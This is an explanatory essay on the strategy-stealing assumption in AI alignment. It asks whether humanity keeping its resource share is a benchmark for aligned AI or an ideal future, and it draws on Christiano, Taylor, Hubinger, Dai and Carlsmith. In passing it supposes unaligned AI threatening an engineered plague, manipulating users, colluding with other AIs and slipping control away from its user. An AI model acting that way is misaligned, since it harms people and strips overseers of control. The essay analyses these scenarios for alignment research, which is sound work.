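# Is keeping humanity's share of resources a test for aligned AI or an ideal of the good future?

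## The argument that aligned AI would preserve humanity's share

The strategy-stealing assumption is an idea about what happens when people and machines with different goals compete for control of the long-run future. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set it out in a 2019 post of the same name on the AI Alignment Forum. He supposed that AI systems with their own goals control 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans also have AI that does what they want and is just as good at gaining influence, they can expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

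"Humans keep 99%" could be good news in two ways. It could mean that safe AI passed a test by competing as well as dangerous AI. It could also mean that the world went well because humanity held on to what it had. A person can accept the first claim while rejecting the second.

### Aligned, and able to compete

Christiano uses "aligned" in a narrow sense. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition covers motive but not knowledge or skill, so an aligned AI, like a human assistant who is trying their hardest, may misread an instruction or buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges. An unaligned AI pursues some other goal. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, Christiano gave the field's stock example of a system that works to ensure there are a lot of paperclips in the long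 run, while humanity wants human flourishing.

An AI can meet this definition and still be slow, expensive or overly cautious. That matters because its owners share the world with people who built other kinds of AI. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an unaligned AI starts with 1% of resources and humans with 99%. If the unaligned AI's holdings grow by 10% a year and the humans' by 8%, because their safety measures slow them down, the unaligned AI will hold more than they do after about 250 years. The humans' own AI would never have harmed them, but they would still end up with the smaller share because it didn't keep up.

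The same disadvantage also affects which systems get built. If safe systems are weaker, the strongest systems will tend to come from whoever accepts the most risk, and a cautious company or country has to choose between falling behind and dropping its precautions. Governments could ban the risky systems, but enforcing a ban is hard at home and harder across borders. So Christiano wants alignment methods that put their users at little or no disadvantage. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, however, Joe Carlsmith explicitly leaves out of the problem the ability to keep pace with extremely incautious actors, which he calls "fully competitive safety", and he is willing to give up some of AI's benefits for safety.

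### Ninety-nine groups against one

Christiano credits the argument for the 99% figure to Jessica Taylor. In his version, humans are divided into 99 groups, each with 1% of the world's resources, and an unaligned AI has the remaining 1%. The argument assumes that each human group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does. The AI then differs from the other groups only in what it will eventually do with its winnings, so there is no reason to expect it to win more than they do. Since the 100 groups have equal expected shares that add up to 100%, each expects 1%, and the human groups together expect 99%.

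Taylor's own post, *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, contains a theorem with stricter conditions. In a unit-sum game, as she defines it, each player chooses an action, and the rules then give every player a non-negative share. The shares always add up to 1, so one player gains only what others lose. The shares may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is the (possibly random) way in which they choose.

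Taylor proves that in a symmetric unit-sum game, for any whole number k greater than 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can get at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, given the policies of everyone else and whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. When k is 100, this means that a coalition of 99% of the players can get at least 99% of the shares in expectation.

To illustrate the proof, suppose there are 1,000 players, 990 of them in the coalition, and the other ten act as a single team. The coalition splits into 99 teams of ten. Each team picks its actions at random from the same distribution that the opposing ten use, independently of the other teams. By symmetry, all 100 teams have the same expected share. Since the shares add up to 1, the opposing ten can expect at most 1/100, and the rest goes to the coalition.

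Some of these conditions are weaker than they look. The coalition doesn't need good guesses about the unknown fact, because its teams do as well or as badly as their opponents in every possible world. It also doesn't need to be better organised than the other side. Taylor notes that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, but her construction requires secret coordination only within each team of ten, which is no more than the opposing ten need.

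But the coalition needs to know its opponents' policies, and Taylor sees this as the main difficulty. In the real world, the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. A plan to buy the land next door is useless to somebody with different neighbours. So an "action" in the theorem has to mean something like a general method for turning one's circumstances into a plan. Taylor grants that it isn't obvious how to interpret a rival's behaviour as such a method, let alone copy it.

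The guarantee can also fall short of "everyone keeps their share". A coalition with 60% of the players doesn't reach the two-thirds that k = 3 requires, so it is guaranteed only half, the k = 2 amount. A commenter under Taylor's post pointed out that the bound cannot be improved, as a small game shows. Five players each pick red or blue, and those on the less popular colour split the whole prize. Two players team up and pick one colour each. If the other three all choose the same colour, the teammate on the other colour takes everything. If they split two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, so each side gets half. The three players, 60% of the total, therefore get at most half the prize.

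The symmetry argument gives large majorities something closer to real protection but does not protect minorities. Taylor proves this too, with a game in which everyone names a number from 1 to k and the prize goes to those who named the majority's number. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number, outsiders have a 1-in-k chance of guessing it, so for large k the majority takes nearly everything. The argument therefore helps humans only while they and their aligned AI are the large coalition. It would not protect them if unaligned systems held most of the world's resources.

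### The assumption and its name

Taylor's game is symmetric by definition. Because the real world isn't, Christiano needs the strategy-stealing assumption to apply her result to it. He assumes that for any plan an unaligned AI might have for shaping the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a corresponding plan that would win them a comparable amount of flexible influence.

He gives some reasons to take this seriously as a default. He expects groups with different preferences to tend towards efficient outcomes over time, because everybody would agree to change an inefficient one, though he adds that bargaining can break down. The remaining question is whose preferences count for how much. Present choices hardly affect the total at stake. Faster space colonisation would bring in more resources, but our decisions shift its timing by decades, while the relevant astronomical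 events take millions of millennia. Extinction aside, people and AIs are therefore mostly competing over the division of a fixed total, which is why a unit-sum game is a reasonable model. Much of that competition consists of gathering resources, where imitation is simplest because an aligned AI can make money exactly as an unaligned one would and put it in a different bank account.

Christiano doesn't think there is a clean argument for the assumption. He lists eleven ways it could fail, and the first and most important is that nobody learns how to build aligned AI. He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to work with.

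The name comes from the mathematics of board games. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. In 1949, according to Cut the Knot's *Hex Can't End in a Draw*, John Nash showed that whoever moves first can force a win. Jorge Nuno Silva (2007) gives the reasoning. Suppose Black moves first. Because Hex cannot end in a draw, one player must have a winning strategy. If it were White, Black could open with a random move and then play as if he were White, using White's winning strategy, since an extra stone never hurts a player in Hex. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so Black must have the winning strategy. Nash's proof shows only that this strategy exists and, as the International Computer Games Association's *Hex Information* points out, gives Black no clues about how to win.

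White's strategy in this proof is hypothetical, so Black doesn't actually steal anything, and the same is true in the AI case. In the comments under the post, Wei Dai asked Christiano why he didn't call it "strategy matching" instead. Christiano answered that strategy-stealing doesn't usually involve actual stealing, only the use of a strategy that the second player could hypothetically have followed. He imagined that an aligned AI would find its plan with whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used, and would come to know the same facts about how to gain influence, rather than watching the unaligned AI and copying its plan.

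Taylor's theorem requires the coalition to know what its opponents are doing. Christiano instead assumes that the aligned system is as good at finding strategies as its rival, so it never needs to see the rival's strategy. This mostly removes the difficulty Taylor left open, which was how to translate another agent's plan into one's own circumstances, but the argument now depends on whether anyone can build an aligned system with that ability.

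### Influence to spend later

A paperclip maximiser can start immediately on whatever leads to the most paperclips. Humans are at a disadvantage because they don't know what they want. They disagree about what a good long-run future would contain, and most have hardly thought about it. If their AI had to commit to a final goal before it could compete, it would have to either wait while its rivals moved ahead or lock in a goal that people might later regret.

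This is why the assumption specifies "flexible" influence, meaning influence over the future whose holder can decide later how to use it, such as money or control of a company that keeps earning it. When Dai pressed him on what instruction a person would give such an AI, Christiano suggested something like making money and keeping the user in charge of the company and whatever it earns, rather than "start a car company". Better still, he said, would be "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He argued that an AI that understood nothing else about its user could at least look for strategies that are useful for a wide range of long-term goals.

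So the assumption requires that humans with aligned AI can compete as effectively as an unaligned AI, and that they can do so while leaving their final goal open. In the same discussion, Christiano reduced the assumption to the claim that a good plan for shaping the long run can be translated into a plan for gaining flexible influence. But a paperclip maximiser could put everything into machines that are useful only for making paperclips, and there may be no version of that plan that leaves its owner free to choose another goal. If the general-purpose version is always a little less efficient than the committed one, then humans who keep their options open lose influence, and their 99% shrinks.

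### Two readings of 99%

In his first paragraph, Christiano hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up "being used for stuff-humans-like". His symmetry argument, however, concludes that groups of humans will hold 99% of the influence. Getting from that conclusion to his hope requires the further assumption that people who hold influence will use it for things they are glad of.

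Dai noticed a similar gap. He asked whether "strategy-stealing assumption" covered only the claim about flexible influence, or also the claim that, given what human values and the universe are like, capturing this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. He thought people, himself included, were sliding between the two meanings.

Under the resource-share criterion, humans should end with at least the share of influence they began with. The criterion can be read as a competitiveness benchmark, which tests whether the people who use an AI design lose any influence because it is aligned. It can also be read as an ideal of the good future, meaning that humanity keeping its 99% is a large part of what would make things turn out well.

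These readings lead to different conclusions in simple cases. Suppose one family owns the entire human share and has perfectly aligned AI. Its users have lost nothing through the AI's design, so the design meets the benchmark, but whether that future is good depends on facts about the family that the benchmark leaves out. Or suppose humans keep their 99% for a thousand years and then, after long reflection, give a third of it to other beings they have come to care about. Their AI has not failed, since flexible influence was meant to let them make choices like this one, but the gift would count as a loss under a literal reading of the ideal.

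Taylor's theorem and Christiano's argument are about expected shares, and a 99% chance of everything with a 1% chance of nothing has the same expected share as a certain 99%. The difference between the two may not matter much for comparing AI designs, but it matters a great deal for judging a future, because the first carries a 1% chance that people are left with nothing. The benchmark also doesn't settle what share would be enough. It takes the starting point as given, so if unaligned systems already held 40% of the world's resources, an aligned AI that preserved the remaining 60% would pass just as fully as the one in Christiano's example.

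## What the competitiveness benchmark measures and where it fails

In the competitiveness benchmark, two groups start with the same resources, information and technology. One group uses the aligned AI design under test, and the other is an unaligned AI that pursues its own goal by the best methods available. The two groups compete, and the benchmark compares how much flexible influence each has gained. The design passes if its users end up, on average, with about as much as their rival. If they end up with 80% as much, alignment has reduced their influence by a fifth.

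The benchmark is demanding because *The strategy-stealing assumption* covers every strategy an unaligned AI could use. A design may keep up in trade and research and still fail because its users cannot counter one particular move, such as a threat to destroy the world.

Equal starting points also separate two kinds of loss. In *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an investor with $100 gives $50 to a firm that refuses to return it. The firm triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles theirs. The investor loses half the money at once by mistake, and slower growth then cuts their share of the combined total from 50% to 12% after five years. The benchmark measures only the loss from slower growth. An AI design with a perfect score would keep the investor at half of the combined total, but it wouldn't bring back the lost $50.

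### Alignment, corrigibility and human control

An aligned AI can fail the benchmark because it is slow or overcautious, but without alignment there may be no way to pass. Christiano imagines a world in which all smart AIs inevitably want to make paperclips. Someone who also wants paperclips can get them by building a very smart AI, but that plan is useless to anyone who wants something else.

A corrigible AI cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, and it doesn't deceive them to prevent this. In the comments under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai argued that corrigibility conflicts with competitiveness. People make mistakes about what will serve them in the long run, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans for its user's real goals with superhuman skill. An unaligned AI has no user whose mistakes it must respect, so it can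 take advantage of this weakness.

Christiano replied that he had in mind what people would want on reflection, which includes useful resources they haven't thought of themselves. If a user comes to believe that other agents are gathering more useful resources than their own AI is, then by the user's own standards the AI should do what the others are doing. Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI, where a player may know that the opponent is taking better positions but have no way to respond except to hand every decision to an AI that plays purely to win. Christiano had said he wouldn't have much time to continue, and the exchange ended there. If Dai is right, a design might have to become harder for its users to direct in order to pass the benchmark.

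The benchmark also doesn't measure human control. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent supplies the values, and the children are what the parent cares about. Carlsmith expects biological human labour to become "wildly uncompetitive" once AI is advanced enough, but he doesn't think it follows that human values will. A design could therefore pass the benchmark in a world where no human does any useful work.

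Humans could also stay in control with a design that fails the benchmark. Christiano points out that a large human majority doesn't have to match a minority's strategies, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. A government with inferior AI could hold on to power by outlawing better AI. Safety would then depend on enforcement, which would matter less with a competitive design.

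### Hubinger's formal version

In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger turned part of this idea into a formula. He starts with a measure of optimization power by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, which captures how hard it would be to do as well by luck. Draw actions at random and see what fraction of them score at least as well as the action the agent chose. If the fraction is one in 1,024, the action has 10 bits of optimization power, because one has to halve the set of possible actions ten times to get down to actions that good. For an action a*, a goal U that gives each action a score, and a probability distribution p over actions:

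opt(a*) = −log₂ P(U(a) ≥ U(a*)), where a is a random draw from p

Hubinger uses quantilizers to measure a whole AI model. A q-quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction q of actions, ranked by the goal. With q = 0.1, this is roughly like drawing ten actions at random and keeping the best. Hubinger looks for a quantilizer that does as well as the model and scores the model at −log₂ q bits. He defines this q as the smallest fraction whose quantilizer does at least as well as the model, but it should be the largest, because smaller fractions make stronger quantilizers. For p, the distribution the quantilizer draws from, he suggests a universal prior, which gives more weight to simpler policies.

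In this framework, a training procedure takes a goal and produces a model that pursues it. Hubinger calls the procedure compatible with strategy-stealing if it is about equally good at producing models for every goal in some set Y. More precisely, the standard deviation of opt(train(U)) across the goals U in Y should be small, where train(U) is the model trained on U. Measuring opt in bits makes hard and easy goals comparable. Curing a disease is harder than selling advertisements, but a plan for either can be among the best millionth of all possible plans for that goal.

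Suppose, with invented figures, that one procedure achieves 20 bits when the goal is profit, 20 when it is market share and 5 when it is public welfare. Its plans for profit are in the top millionth, while its plans for public welfare are in the top 1/32. The standard deviation is about 7 bits, which is a poor result. Another procedure that achieves 8 bits on all three goals has a standard deviation of zero.

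The procedure with 8 bits everywhere meets Hubinger's condition perfectly, but a rival with 20 bits would beat it at anything. Hubinger's formula compares how well a design serves one goal with how well it serves another, and leaves out how the design does against a competitor. He acknowledges this, describing his version as a property of a single system or training procedure, while other people's versions describe a whole deployment or a collection of AIs. He thinks his version is more useful in a world where one system dominates, or where all the powerful systems are alike, because there may be no rival to compare with.

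Whether a procedure meets the condition also depends on the choice of Y. Hubinger proposes that Y contain the values people might want AI systems to pursue. That would exclude filling the universe with paperclips, so a procedure that was far better at making paperclips than at anything in Y would still meet the condition. To cover the contest between humans and unaligned AI, Y has to include the goals that the unaligned AIs might have.

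The measure can also be undefined, or make actions look more optimized than they are, if a goal gives the same score to all of the best actions. A commenter pointed out that an algorithm might work equally well for every goal but contain a description of the goal in its code. Longer descriptions would then produce differences unrelated to ability, so the commenter recommended correcting for description length. Another wondered whether this was a flaw, since people with other goals can't really use an algorithm with a fixed goal until somebody rewrites it.

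### Designs that favour some goals

Lukas Finnveden, in a comment under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, grouped most of the eleven failures Christiano lists under three causes: some goals make it easier to gather influence than others; the world isn't zero-sum, so a group can gain by threatening to destroy things; and people want things other than long-run influence.

Training usually works by scoring what an AI does, so AIs get better at pursuing goals that are easy to score accurately. Suppose two people use the same AI design. One wants as much money as possible, and the other wants her town to be a good place to live. The first user's AI gets exact feedback and finds excellent plans for making money. The second user's AI gets feedback on a proxy, perhaps house prices or survey results, and finds excellent plans for raising that. Both AIs may be trying to do what their users want,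 but the first user gets far more of what he wants. If many people rely on such designs, the future gradually goes to those whose goals are easy to specify.

The same thing can happen among one person's values. Hubinger imagines an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Pichai wants Google to make money, and presumably he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If his AI is much better at making money than at serving his other values, he might give it a great deal of power without realising that this will come at the expense of those values. Or he might see the problem and have to do it anyway, because Google competes with companies that use similar systems.

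Asking the AI for flexible influence would not fully avoid the scoring problem. The woman who cares about her town could ask for money now and decide later how to spend it, and money is easy to score. But Christiano's version of the instruction also asks the AI to keep her in control of what it earns, and control is much harder to score. An AI that had learned from scores might build up a fortune while the decisions that matter moved into contracts and subsidiaries that she couldn't follow. She would then have money without much flexible influence, and the design would fail the test even though her accounts looked healthy. Even if she kept control, she would still need the AI's help to turn the money into a better town, and it would be no better at that than before.

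Persuasion can favour simple goals as well. Christiano suggests that it might be easier to convince people of an ideology like "maximize the complexity of the universe" than of subtler values. Groups with the simple ideology could then grow by persuasion, and groups with subtler values couldn't copy that strategy.

An aligned AI also has a weakness that its rival may lack. If its goal is to do what a particular human wants, it needs that human to stay alive and keep having wants worth serving. A paperclip maximiser could threaten to release an engineered plague, or manipulate the human into wanting something else. People could protect themselves by living in isolation and talking to hardly anyone, but many would refuse to live like that. Christiano notes that the rival may be vulnerable too, because machines depend on complex infrastructure that an opponent can attack. He thinks humans could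 go into storage as a last resort and wake up later, though he says this almost certainly won't be necessary.

One side may understand a strategy and still be unable to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go partly by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations, something a human player can't do. But a hedge fund that had a rival's training code and data could run the same model without hiring equally good engineers. The essay therefore presents interpretability research, which tries to work out how AI systems think, as a way to make their strategies available to humans.

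### Spending on the present

Humans could also lose part of their share with a design that passes the test. People use most of their resources for things other than influencing the distant future, such as food, housing and holidays. Christiano supposes that an unaligned AI spends its whole 1% of the world's resources on the long run, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%. The humans are then putting in 9.9 units against the AI's 1. If influence is proportional to spending, the AI gets

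1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9.2%

of the long-run influence, which Christiano rounds to 10%. The humans have about 91%, although their AI is exactly as good as their rival's.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. His simplest approximation counts only the long-term part of people's preferences, so humans put 9.9 units into a long-term fund and use the rest for other things. If the fund then grows as fast as the AI's holdings, the split between humans and the AI stays at about 91 to 9. He adds that a human majority might even recover the advantage, for instance by taxing savers.

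The loss happens only once if people leave the fund alone. If they instead keep consuming nine tenths of what they have each period, while both sides' remaining resources grow at the same rate, the AI's share after n periods is 1 / (1 + 99 × 0.1ⁿ). That is 9.2% after one period and just over 50% after two. Saving more only delays this. If humans consume a tenth each period, the AI passes half after 44 periods. They avoid this if their consumption eventually becomes a negligible part of their wealth, which is plausible for people who are already enormously rich but isn't guaranteed.

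Dai thought Christiano's treatment was "too glib". If people would conclude on reflection that they should have cared much more about the long run, even a single loss could deprive them of a large part of the universe's potential value. Christiano agreed that he worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Unaligned AI would gain a larger share of influence if they simply dropped out of the competition, and a still larger share if they gave it their resources.

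In all of these cases, the humans lose share because of how they use their resources. Building a more capable aligned AI can't fix that, so a falling human share is not by itself evidence that a design has failed the benchmark.

### Threats in a world that can shrink

*Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* derives a guaranteed share from equal performance only because the shares always add up to 1. Without a fixed total, imitation guarantees only that the two sides do equally well, which can happen even in a ruined world. If a small group can gain by threatening ruin, copying its threats gives the majority the power to ruin a world it wants to keep.

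Christiano includes "value-sensitive bargaining" among his eleven failures. Suppose that 99% of agents have values X and 1% have values Y, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The X-agents can't copy this threat because they have far more to lose. Christiano had no strong view about how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being a big deal. He was less worried about a related failure, recklessness, in which people who don't mind if the world ends can use productive but dangerous technologies that cautious people have to avoid. He thought it much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident.

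In 2026, Dai offered a small game to show how a cautious player loses even when both players think only about consequences. There are two players, A and B, and at most one of them can win. The outcomes are worth the following amounts to each:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering lets B win. If A passes, B has the same three choices, and the button now gives B the 60% chance of winning. If B passes too, each player has a 50% chance of winning.

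To solve the game, start with B's decision. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this, and has three options:

- Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- Passing leads B to press, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A.
- Surrendering is worth 2.

B's willingness to take the risk is enough to make A surrender, so neither player actually takes it. B wins with certainty, although both had access to the same button and A had it first.

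A can't copy B's strategy because they feel differently about ruin. B sees losing to A as just as bad as everyone losing, so B loses nothing extra by gambling. A would much rather see B win than see everyone lose. Switching the order of play wouldn't help A. If B went first, B would press at once for 1.8, because if it didn't, A would pass and leave B with only 1.5.

B's advantage also depends on the chance of ruin. If the other player won whenever the button failed, pressing would be worth 2.6 to A, passing 2.4 and surrendering still 2, so A would press and win 60% of the time. Exactly one player would always win, as in a unit-sum game, and B would have nothing to threaten A with.

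### How close the long run is to a fixed total

Dai concluded that strategy-stealing doesn't apply to a world that is obviously not zero-sum, and least of all to races to develop technology. He was puzzled that the idea had so much influence among AI safety researchers, such as Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt replied that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the situation is mostly unit-sum for longtermists, who care above all about the very long-run future. They mostly care about long-run resources, and he thinks the quantity of those is nearly fixed. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a different state and destroys everything it reaches. He also granted that people might need extreme measures to defend themselves, such as living in a sealed bunker with almost no outside information.

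This reply does not cover the period before anyone has solved alignment, when a race could end in catastrophe, and Dai's button most obviously models that period. For the period afterwards, the dispute turned to space settlement. Dai cited Hanson's unpublished paper *Burning the cosmic commons* (1998), which is about competition between interstellar colonists. Hanson argues that if nothing can travel faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how frontier colonists behave, including how many ships they launch and how fast the ships fly. Dai took this to mean that space is closer to a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone uses up a shared resource for fear that others will get it first. In such a race, colonists burn much of the universe's matter and energy to reach the rest sooner.

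Greenblatt thought this possible but pretty unlikely. As he understood it, a civilisation can send out an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed using a very small fraction of its resources, so burning more wouldn't help. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously. Dai objected that the energy needed rises steeply as a ship approaches the speed of light, and that a ship also has to carry what it needs to slow down, defend itself and build. Another participant answered that beyond some point extra speed makes no meaningful difference. Dai accepted this but said colonists could spend the resources on more ships instead.

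He illustrated the point with a model. Two players each own half of Galaxy 1, and they compete for Galaxy 2 by using up part of what they own. If player A uses up an amount c_A and player B uses up c_B, then A ends with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

The first term is what A has left of Galaxy 1, and the second is A's share of Galaxy 2. When both players use up 0.25, neither can do better by changing only their own effort. They split Galaxy 2 evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If both had agreed to make only a token effort, each would have had almost 1. The race destroys a quarter of what they could have had between them.

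The model supports Dai's claim that the total isn't fixed, but each player still ends up with half of what remains, as the strategy-stealing argument predicts. The cautious side loses its share only if the players also want different things, as they do in the button game.

Greenblatt had also suggested that negotiation over space would be fairly easy, given the values he expected the negotiators to have. Dai replied that the argument fails even if negotiation is easy. In his game the players reach an efficient outcome without a fight, but the cautious player still does worse because only the other player can credibly threaten to risk everything. He gave two more reasons to doubt that the total is fixed. Wars could destroy large parts of the universe's resources, and even the possibility of war gives some parties leverage. The usefulness of a black hole may also grow faster than its mass,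 in which case the total value depends on how the players divide the matter.

Nobody in the exchange settled the physics. One participant doubted that the assumption had as much uncritical support as Dai feared, and said that people mostly use it as a starting point for asking why it would fail in a given situation. In an informal poll attached to *The strategy-stealing assumption*, 23 readers estimated the probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. Their answers ranged from 5% to 75%, with a median of 28%. Most respondents therefore thought the assumption was probably not good enough to act on, which fits the participant's doubt, but the respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence about the field.

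### Values that compete badly

Carlsmith treats races that waste resources as a different problem from failures of strategy-stealing. In a wasteful race, such as an arms race, everyone would prefer that they all held back, so they have a common interest in an agreement. Better technology may make such agreements easier to keep. Carlsmith is optimistic about avoiding many of these races. He worries more that good values could be at a disadvantage even where nobody wastes anything.

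He separates two competitive disadvantages that people often discuss together. The first comes from the difficulty of giving an AI good values, perhaps because goodness is harder to measure than clicks. Technical alignment research tries to remove this disadvantage. The second comes from the content of the values. Someone who refuses to lie or steal may lose to someone who will do both, even with the help of a perfectly aligned AI, because the AI would also refuse. Either disadvantage can cause a low score on the benchmark, but better engineering can remove only the first.

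His main example is a value system he calls "locust-like". A paperclip maximiser has a reason to save resources, because it wants to turn them into paperclips. A locust wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, so it would burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Humans and a paperclip maximiser could agree not to burn galaxies, since both would lose by it, but a locust has no reason to agree.

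Dai's two-galaxy model can show how large the disadvantage is. Suppose B is a locust and uses up its whole half of Galaxy 1. A's best response is to use up about 0.21 of Galaxy 1, which wins it only 29% of Galaxy 2. A could copy the locust and win half of Galaxy 2, but it would then have nothing left of Galaxy 1 and would finish with 0.5 galaxies in total instead of 0.59.

How much this matters depends on whether locusts can gain much by rushing or attacking. A commenter under the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that space is "defense dominant", meaning that whoever already holds a region can easily keep it. On that view, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident about defence in space, which surprises him. The commenter agreed that people would need serious precautions if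 defence isn't that easy, or if nobody yet knows.

Carlsmith lists several other ways good values could fall behind. The most effective strategy might involve great suffering or tyranny, which good agents would count against it and their rivals wouldn't. Good agents might spend effort ensuring that their successors share their values, while others don't care what their successors want. And an agent that never stops to reflect may move faster, even if it is making a mistake by its own standards.

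He also doubts that competitiveness is a single quantity. A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. The winner can also depend on the setting, as when a shark beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. If AI designs are like this, the benchmark measures how a design does against particular rivals in particular conditions, so a design that passes in today's economy might fail in a war or a race through space.

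The usual answer to inherent disadvantages is to restrict the competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locust-like agents or by limiting military build-up and the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such restriction. He also finds it frightening, because whoever had the power to prevent such competitors could also use it to stop people from growing, experimenting and disagreeing.

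## Whether the benchmark was offered as an ideal

The choice between restricting competition and living with its results depends on what kind of future people should want, and a benchmark for AI designs can't settle that. The evidence of whether Christiano thought it could is in his 2019 post, his replies to the comments under it, and his 2013 and 2021 essays on what would make the long run go well.

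### A lowered goal

At the end of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano says the idea matters for alignment research because it lets researchers formalize "lowered goalposts", where they only have to make sure that AI is compatible with strategy-stealing. He adds that these lowered goalposts are an important part of why he thinks alignment can be solved.

The lower goal requires researchers to know less about human values. A more ambitious plan would require someone to work out what people really want from the long run and build an AI that pursues it. Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment had already set that problem aside. In a summary he posted under the 2019 post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that if the assumption holds and humans control most of the resources, aligned AI only needs to be as capable as its rival, not better to make up for people's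 uncertainty about what they want.

This is good evidence for the benchmark reading. People often choose a research target partly because they can reach it, but it would be odd to choose an account of the good future that way. In a talk on alignment research from his time at OpenAI, Christiano also set out to relate the pieces of alignment to "the broader project of making AI go well". If alignment is one part of that project, a standard for alignment methods covers only that part.

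His remark that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" shows that the assumption is a factual claim, since nobody calls an ideal approximately true. But the remark is weaker evidence than it looks against the benchmark being an ideal. Somebody could hold the ideal that humans should keep their share while believing that people will only roughly achieve it.

Readers at the time mostly treated the assumption as a tool, and used this way it is helpful even where it is false. Hubinger, nominating the post for a review of the best writing of 2019, called it a great framework for analysing what people need to do to make AI go well, since the ways the assumption fails point to the problems they need to solve.

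### Losses that did not worry him

The second of the eleven failures Christiano lists is "value drift over generations". He imagines a 16th-century noble who has very specific preferences about the future but hardly any way to act on them, because the values of people today come from a complicated mix of human nature and the modern environment. If the noble instead thought that later generations would be wiser and should get what they want, he would only have to wait and help make sure that civilisation didn't do anything rash.

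Christiano calls value drift across generations the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. Judged by his own specific preferences, the first noble has lost nearly all his influence. But Christiano says he doesn't worry about this much. Our values are the product of many generations that each gave way to the next, so he is inclined to "pay it forward". He also feels that he is more right than earlier generations were, so he is open to the possibility that later ones will be more right still. His first guess is that he is perhaps ten times less worried about this than about other kinds of value drift.

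If keeping one's share were the ideal, replacement by the next generation should be among the worst items on the list, since the loss is almost total and every generation suffers it. A defender of the broad reading could answer that humanity as a whole loses nothing when one generation replaces another. But Christiano doesn't rest his case on the heirs being human. He is less happy about descendants whose values have shifted through genetic engineering or some alien interaction of technology and culture. He finds it "much less clear" under what conditions he should empathise with AI, so he is doubtful but doesn't rule it out. He seems to care about whether he can endorse the heirs and the process that produced them. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years, which would let people choose whether to hand over to a new generation at all.

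He also doesn't expect people to keep holding separate shares. He writes that if a group of powerful agents decides what to do with the universe, they probably won't each control a slice and make independent decisions. They may trade, fight, or care what the others do with their parts, or the arrangement may be one nobody has anticipated. He could regret this outcome even though he forecasts it, but his worry in that passage is that a minority could use threats to get more than its share, and he shows no attachment to the separate slices themselves.

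Christiano's treatment of coordination is harder to reconcile with an ideal in which everybody keeps what they have. Unaligned AIs with explicit goals might merge into one efficient coalition by agreeing on a compromise between those goals. Humans would find this difficult because they can't yet state their goals. He suggests, among other things, that humans hold a lottery to concentrate their influence.

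Suppose that the 99 human groups each put their 1% into a fair lottery. Every group has a 1-in-99 chance of winning 99%, so its expected share is still 1%. Afterwards, one group holds everything that humans own and the other 98 hold nothing. The lottery changes neither the human total nor any group's expected share, so the worlds before and after it score the same on the benchmark. Someone who valued the shares themselves would see a catastrophe for 98 of the 99 groups. Christiano softens the result by suggesting that people take time to become wiser and bargain over what to do with the universe before they know who has won. That helps by changing how people decide, but the benchmark measures only how much they hold.

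### Where the post reaches further

Christiano nevertheless opens the post with the hope that 99% of the universe's resources will go to things humans like. He then writes that Taylor argued "for this conclusion", although her theorem is not about whether the winners will like what they do with the prize. Someone reading only these sentences would reasonably take them as a description of success.

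His model of the long run supports the same conclusion. In it, our decisions mostly affect how much weight each set of preferences gets, so anyone who accepts the model and cares about the long run has little to care about except extinction and shares of resources.

But this model describes what will determine the outcome and doesn't rank the possible outcomes. Somebody who thought human preferences were mostly terrible could accept all of it and still hope that humans lose. The model supports an ideal only if one adds that human preferences deserve weight.

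The list of failures is better evidence for the broad reading. Many of the eleven have nothing to do with whether a particular AI design handicaps its users. A perfect design wouldn't stop values from drifting between generations or make people spend less on the present. If Christiano had only wanted a test for engineers, he could have left these out. He includes them because he is also asking how much influence people will have in the end, which is a question about the whole future.

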